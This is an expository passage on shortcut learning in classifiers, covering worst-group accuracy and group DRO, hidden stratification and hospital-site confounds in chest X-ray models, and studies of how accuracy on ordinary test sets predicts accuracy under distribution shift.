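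They also divided two existing datasets into groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the suspected cue was gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the suspected cue was negation words. The table shows the test accuracy of standard networks after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Suspected cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
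|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same networks correctly classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training cases in every group. They had fitted the rare exceptions without learning to classify new ones reliably, so breaking down training accuracy by group would not have shown this failure.

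Average accuracy can also change little during training while accuracy in the worst group changes a lot. After one pass through the Waterbirds images, a network scored 93.8 per cent on average and 6.7 per cent in its worst group, close to the 95 and 0 per cent it would have scored using the background alone. After 300 passes, the average had risen by 3.5 percentage points and the worst-group score by 53.

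Small groups are hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 images with the same proportions as the training set would contain about 12 waterbirds on land. If a model is right about 60 per cent of these, the standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 12) ≈ 14 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues avoided having too few rare examples in the test set by placing half of the birds of each kind on each background. They calculated average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Researchers with a fixed collection of real photographs cannot create more examples of the rare groups in this way.

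### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training cases. Sagawa and colleagues used a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over the model's weights, max over groups g of (average loss in g).

The program keeps an importance weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so that cases from that group have more effect on the model.

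With standard settings, this made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1 per cent. A network that fits every training case has almost no loss in any group, so the method has almost nothing to reduce. The method worked once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping early or by penalising large weights. The next table gives worst-group accuracies after they tuned these settings for each method.

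| Dataset | Ordinary training | Every group sampled equally often | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. A developer choosing between the networks by average accuracy would therefore reject the ones that handle the exceptions better. The tuning relied on a validation set with known groups, which for Waterbirds was balanced like the test set. The researchers expect choosing settings to be harder and noisier without such a set.

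A high worst-group score is evidence only about the suspected cue used to define the groups, just as passing a challenge set is evidence only about the cue that the set tests.

### Groups that nobody has recorded

Calculating worst-group accuracy requires knowing which group each case belongs to, though approximate groups can be enough. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7 per cent using the correct groups and 37.8 per cent with ordinary training.

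Missing group labels reduced accuracy more in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022). On the rare Waterbirds groups, group DRO scored 83 per cent with complete group labels but about 44 per cent with partial ones, below the 60 per cent from ordinary training. A version designed for missing labels scored about 65 per cent.

In medicine, the important subgroup may be one that nobody recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the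 condition.

The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not, and 80 per cent had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for the drained cases and 0.77 for the rest. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis, because a pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

This gap does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the scans with drains also had more reliable labels, and they did not edit any drains out of the images. A network can also do badly on a subgroup because its cases are hard. A hip-fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1 per cent of all fractures but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut.

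The researchers also tried to find hidden groups automatically. They clustered the images by the network's internal representations and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster showed drains, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the groups the researchers already knew about.

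*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods such as group DRO assume developers know the groups or can approximate them, but the records needed to define the groups are often incomplete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that dividing cases by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image signal, which clinical records do not include. Clustering may miss these failures too, because training encourages networks to discard those properties from their internal representations.

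### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The site each example came from is nearly always recorded, so it can serve as a subgroup. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images.

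A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC can be higher than both separate ones because AUC measures how often the network scores a patient with pneumonia above one without it. In many pairs from the combined set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so anything that identifies the hospital helps the network rank them correctly.

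The hospital is enough to score well without any medical knowledge. About 91.5 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9 per cent of the others came from the NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is right about pairs that fit this pattern, and is right half the time when both images come from the same place:

0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.857.

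Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program. They also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was correct for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left or right. Covering the marker would not have hidden the hospital, because nearly three quarters of the regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify it.

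To test whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers sampled 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and changed only where the pneumonia cases came from, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
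| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the same two sources. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the experiment varied little else. The decline on the Indiana images is less certain, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the top and middle rows (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

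A large drop at a new site also does not make a model the worst choice. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images fell from 0.931 at those sites to 0.815 in Indiana, but networks trained on images from only one of the two sites scored lower in Indiana, at 0.756 and 0.725. The network trained on both may still have learned more about pneumonia than the others, even though its 0.931 was inflated.

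The problem can also arise within a single hospital. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent, against 32.8 per cent in the emergency department). The researchers later found that the two used different makes of scanner, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

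### COVID-19 and refried beans

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain.

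DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from their training sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. They lost roughly half of their performance above the chance level of 0.5, and training on the Spanish data did not prevent this drop.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excessive complexity did not cause it. Some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without any visible sign of the disease, but counting only patients with signs noted by a radiologist did not eliminate the drop.

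Heat maps had highlighted the left-right markers, so the researchers also swapped the markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is only one pair of images, but it shows directly that the network used a feature unrelated to the disease, which the drop in AUC could only suggest.

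Datasets curated by medical professionals may contain fewer shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested whether networks designed to detect a single image property could tell COVID-19 images from others. Networks that detected sharpness or contrast could do so in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

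Researchers can also expose shortcuts by training a model to predict something that the image cannot show. A team at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer (Shryock, 2024, *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*). Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Like the text-only model that beat radiologists on questions about missing X-rays, these networks must have used information other than the medical findings that the images are meant to provide.

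Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* names differences between clinics and in X-ray equipment as possible sources of the cues the networks used. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to block one cue, the networks used others, and the attempts helped only marginally. An AUC of 0.63 is modest, but many proposed medical discoveries rest on modest scores. This experiment gives a rough idea of how high a score networks can reach when the X-rays contain no real medical finding.

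### When a second site misleads

A model can keep its score at a new hospital and still be using a shortcut, because the new hospital may have the same cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it as a shortcut in both. Patient positioning also differed in the same way in their two datasets. Some of the AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 that remained at new hospitals may therefore have come from shortcuts.

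Shared pre-trained models could make this more common. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, warns that a shortcut in a large pre-trained model can spread to the many diagnostic tasks for which developers adapt it. Separately trained classifiers at two hospitals might then rely on the same shortcut. Instead of looking for a hospital without the cue, researchers can change the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand. *RoentMod*, a model also from 2026, makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays for this purpose.

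A drop in accuracy at another site may not be caused by a shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention several differences between their sources that could affect a score. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used. A model can even score higher at a new site, for example if the test set from its original site has many wrong labels and the new one contains only clear cases.

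A model's performance can drop even on new patients from the same site. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost another year of the pandemic. Attributing a drop to a shortcut requires further evidence, such as an edit that removes the cue or training sets that differ only in the cue's strength.

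### How well accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Despite these cases, ordinary accuracy can still be a guide to accuracy on other data. The best evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on a same-distribution test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, after stretching both scales near 0 and 100 per cent. The points usually lay close to a straight line.

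The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
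| Wildlife cameras, networks already trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models mostly scored lower on the shifted sets, but those that did best on the ordinary test also did best there. In further tests on the small photographs, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line relating the two scores, and rarely off it. The satellite result is especially striking because its shifted score is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For such a task, the model with the highest ordinary test accuracy would be a good choice, even among very different models.

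This is compatible with the finding that retrained copies of one network can score alike on an ordinary test but differently on distorted images. A line can fit closely across models that range from poor to excellent even if models with the same ordinary accuracy vary by a few points around it.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including a set of tissue samples in which models had to detect breast cancer that had spread. Hospitals stain and photograph such samples differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on samples from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

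Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases of this in real data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Researchers often use ordinary accuracy to decide which version of a model to keep, and in such cases they will discard the versions that do best on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the label, can be enough to produce this inverse correlation.

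### A close correlation without the intended rule

Whether the correlation holds depends partly on what happens to the cue. Imagine two models that tell cows from camels. Model A relies on the animal's shape and is right 93 per cent of the time on any background. Model B relies mostly on the background, and is right in 99 per cent of cases where the background agrees with the label and 30 per cent where it does not. If the two agree in a share a of cases, model B's accuracy is

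0.99a + 0.30(1 − a) = 0.30 + 0.69a.

| Background agrees with the label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (ordinary test) | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| 92% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| 80% | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 36.9% |

Model B has the higher accuracy wherever the background agrees with the label in more than about 91 per cent of cases. A shifted test set with 92 per cent agreement would therefore give the same ranking as the ordinary test, even though Model B uses a shortcut. New photographs collected in the same way probably resemble this case, since photographers still find most cows in pastures. A close correlation between accuracy on such a test set and accuracy on the ordinary one may only mean that the same cues still predict the label.

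Experiments with coloured digits show the same pattern. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on two collections where colour was related to the label in the same way, and badly only on a third, where that relation was reversed.

A model's accuracy at one site can therefore predict its accuracy at others without showing which rule it uses. Chest drains, for instance, are a normal part of treatment in any hospital, so a network that relies on them could do well on stored X-rays from many hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, the network might classify a lung as healthy because there is no drain.
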